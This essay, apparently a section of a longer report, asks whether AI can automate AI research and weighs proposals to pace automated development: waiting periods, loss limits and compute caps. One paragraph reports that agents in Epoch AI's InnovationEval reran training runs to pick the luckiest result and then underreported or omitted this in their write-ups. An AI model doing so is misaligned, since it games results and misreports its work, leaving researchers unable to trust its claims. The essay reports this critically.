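If AI is doing so much of the work, we would expect it to be able to reproduce a good piece of recent human research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of this ability. Epoch AI chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a published method that the two models tested had not seen. It trains a language model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and was asked to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one.

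| Model | Had it seen the method? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 15% of the human method's gain, mostly from techniques it already knew |
| Claude Fable 5 | No | No useful method |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably, in training | Best score, from a partial copy of the method, but below the original |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably, in training | Tried to build the method and gave up after poor results |

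Sol gets 35% by a more generous count, but its technique also slowed training, and only the lower figure corrects for that. The two newer models struggled to make a known idea work, which suggests that having the right idea wasn't the only difficulty.

The first two agents also repeated almost identical training runs and kept the luckiest, much as the recommender agents at NetEase could do by accident. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them briefly in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Anyone who used these agents for research would have to check every claimed result, which would offset some of the time they save.

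The test is harder than it may look, because Epoch picked one method that had already succeeded, and most ideas that human researchers try fail. No human team worked on the same problem with 3,000 GPU-hours and without access to the paper, so nobody knows how often good researchers would have passed.

Other attempts to let agents run whole projects have also gone badly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that people had already answered but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the original projects rejected both results. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research problems in which agents had 12 hours and H100 processors and had to design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell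 short of the target.

Inside the companies, people mostly hand over simpler work. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern, which Cawley (2026), in *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, describes as a system for menial tasks. Chan and colleagues report that in OpenAI's tests from the same month, GPT-6 still failed at some research debugging problems that experienced staff can solve in hours or days. Automating menial tasks can still save a research team a great deal of time. By Anthropic's own count, the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

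### How both findings can be true

AECI and InnovationEval measure different things. AECI rises when models get better at tasks with clear answers, and METR limits its estimate to such tasks. Reinforcement learning also works best on these tasks because a computer can score them. A developer can therefore raise its AECI score quickly without its models becoming much better at deciding what is worth inventing. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that AI could rapidly get better at optimising AI while its usefulness in the wider economy grows slowly.

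TasteVal seems to contradict this, because choosing experiments well is a large part of what researchers mean by taste. But its tasks supplied the question to investigate, and an agent can excel at choosing the most informative next experiment on a given problem and still fail to think of a new training method.

Research can also speed up while people keep supplying the ideas. Suppose a researcher spends 80% of the week on well-specified work, such as writing code and running planned experiments, and 20% on deciding what to try. If agents make the first part ten times faster, the whole job speeds up by:

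1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6 times

Even if code could be written instantly, the speed-up would be only fivefold. If the work that needs a person takes up half the week, faster coding can at most double output, as a reader noted in a discussion of a post by METR's Kwa.

Making agents faster at jobs they can already do brings diminishing gains, because the fifth of the week's work that only people can do takes up more and more of the total time. If agents could also do half of that fifth, the maximum speedup would rise from five times to ten. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats these two kinds of progress separately. In its model, better technology increases the amount of AI research each processor supplies and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out the other bottleneck, compute for experiments.

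Automated research can also make a lot of progress without inventing anything. Known techniques that nobody has yet tried on a model can bring real gains, as they did at YouTube and Meta, and a frontier developer probably has a long list of them to try. Agents that work through the list quickly would accelerate progress until the list runs out. If they also learn to add new techniques to it, the acceleration could continue. A year of fast progress would be consistent with either case, and no public measurement can yet distinguish them.

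### Proposals to slow the loop down

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". According to Cotra, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI and not extra compute. Cotra reports that in early November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

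In August, Anthropic told the public that the acceleration from automated R&D was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less sure in the private version of its Risk Report, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it.

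The dispute over 1.97 shows how hard such a rule is to apply. METR's interval for the index runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the best available measurement can't show whether Anthropic is above or below 2. The second condition is no easier to apply, because the answer changes so much when Tadepalli counts research compute. The company that would have to act on the threshold also holds the evidence and decides how much of it outsiders see.

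Many people in the industry want rules that don't depend on one company's judgment. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were asking for the means to slow down, such as ways to verify that everyone is complying, not for an immediate stop.

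In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, external evaluators working inside laboratories and a government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

The wait would act directly on the feedback. Take a developer that needs 90 days to produce each new model with the help of the last:

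| Days to build a model | Models a year without a wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A required wait between rounds of AI development would slow a fast loop more than a slow one. Even if development were instant, a two-month wait would allow at most six rounds a year, and a three-month wait at most four. But the rule would limit the number of rounds, not their size, so a developer could use the wait to plan a bigger step with the model it already has. The rule would also need a definition of a "much stronger" model that a company couldn't avoid by making many small improvements.

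OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that AI companies adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss. Each company would not cross the next limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed point. Pachocki accepted that publishing OpenAI's loss would help competitors but thought shared safety measures were more urgent, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. An advantage of limiting loss rather than compute is that the limit also covers improvements in efficiency, which are mostly what automated research produces.

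Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the company's own loss curve and several doubts. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A limit on loss would not have prevented any of that gain. It might also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, or to use the wait to develop better training methods for when the limit lifts.

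Tadepalli's analysis points towards restricting research compute instead. If experiments are half of what drives software progress, capping them would slow both human and AI researchers, and processors are easier to count than ideas. The cap would also slow safety research, unless the rule exempted it and somebody policed the exemption.

Some object to all such rules because of who would benefit. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would write rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, since a rule that slows everyone preserves the lead of whoever is ahead. It applies less to the waiting period than to licensing, because the waiting period would bind only developers with much stronger models to hold back. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways of pacing automated research, but warn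 that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

They would start with compulsory reporting to governments and outside auditors. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that would help most: how fast software efficiency is growing, how each company divides its research budget between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. These figures would resolve much of the disagreement about r, the compute bottleneck and METR's 80%. They also overlap with what Anthropic had METR remove, so companies would probably agree to share them with an auditor long before agreeing to publish them.
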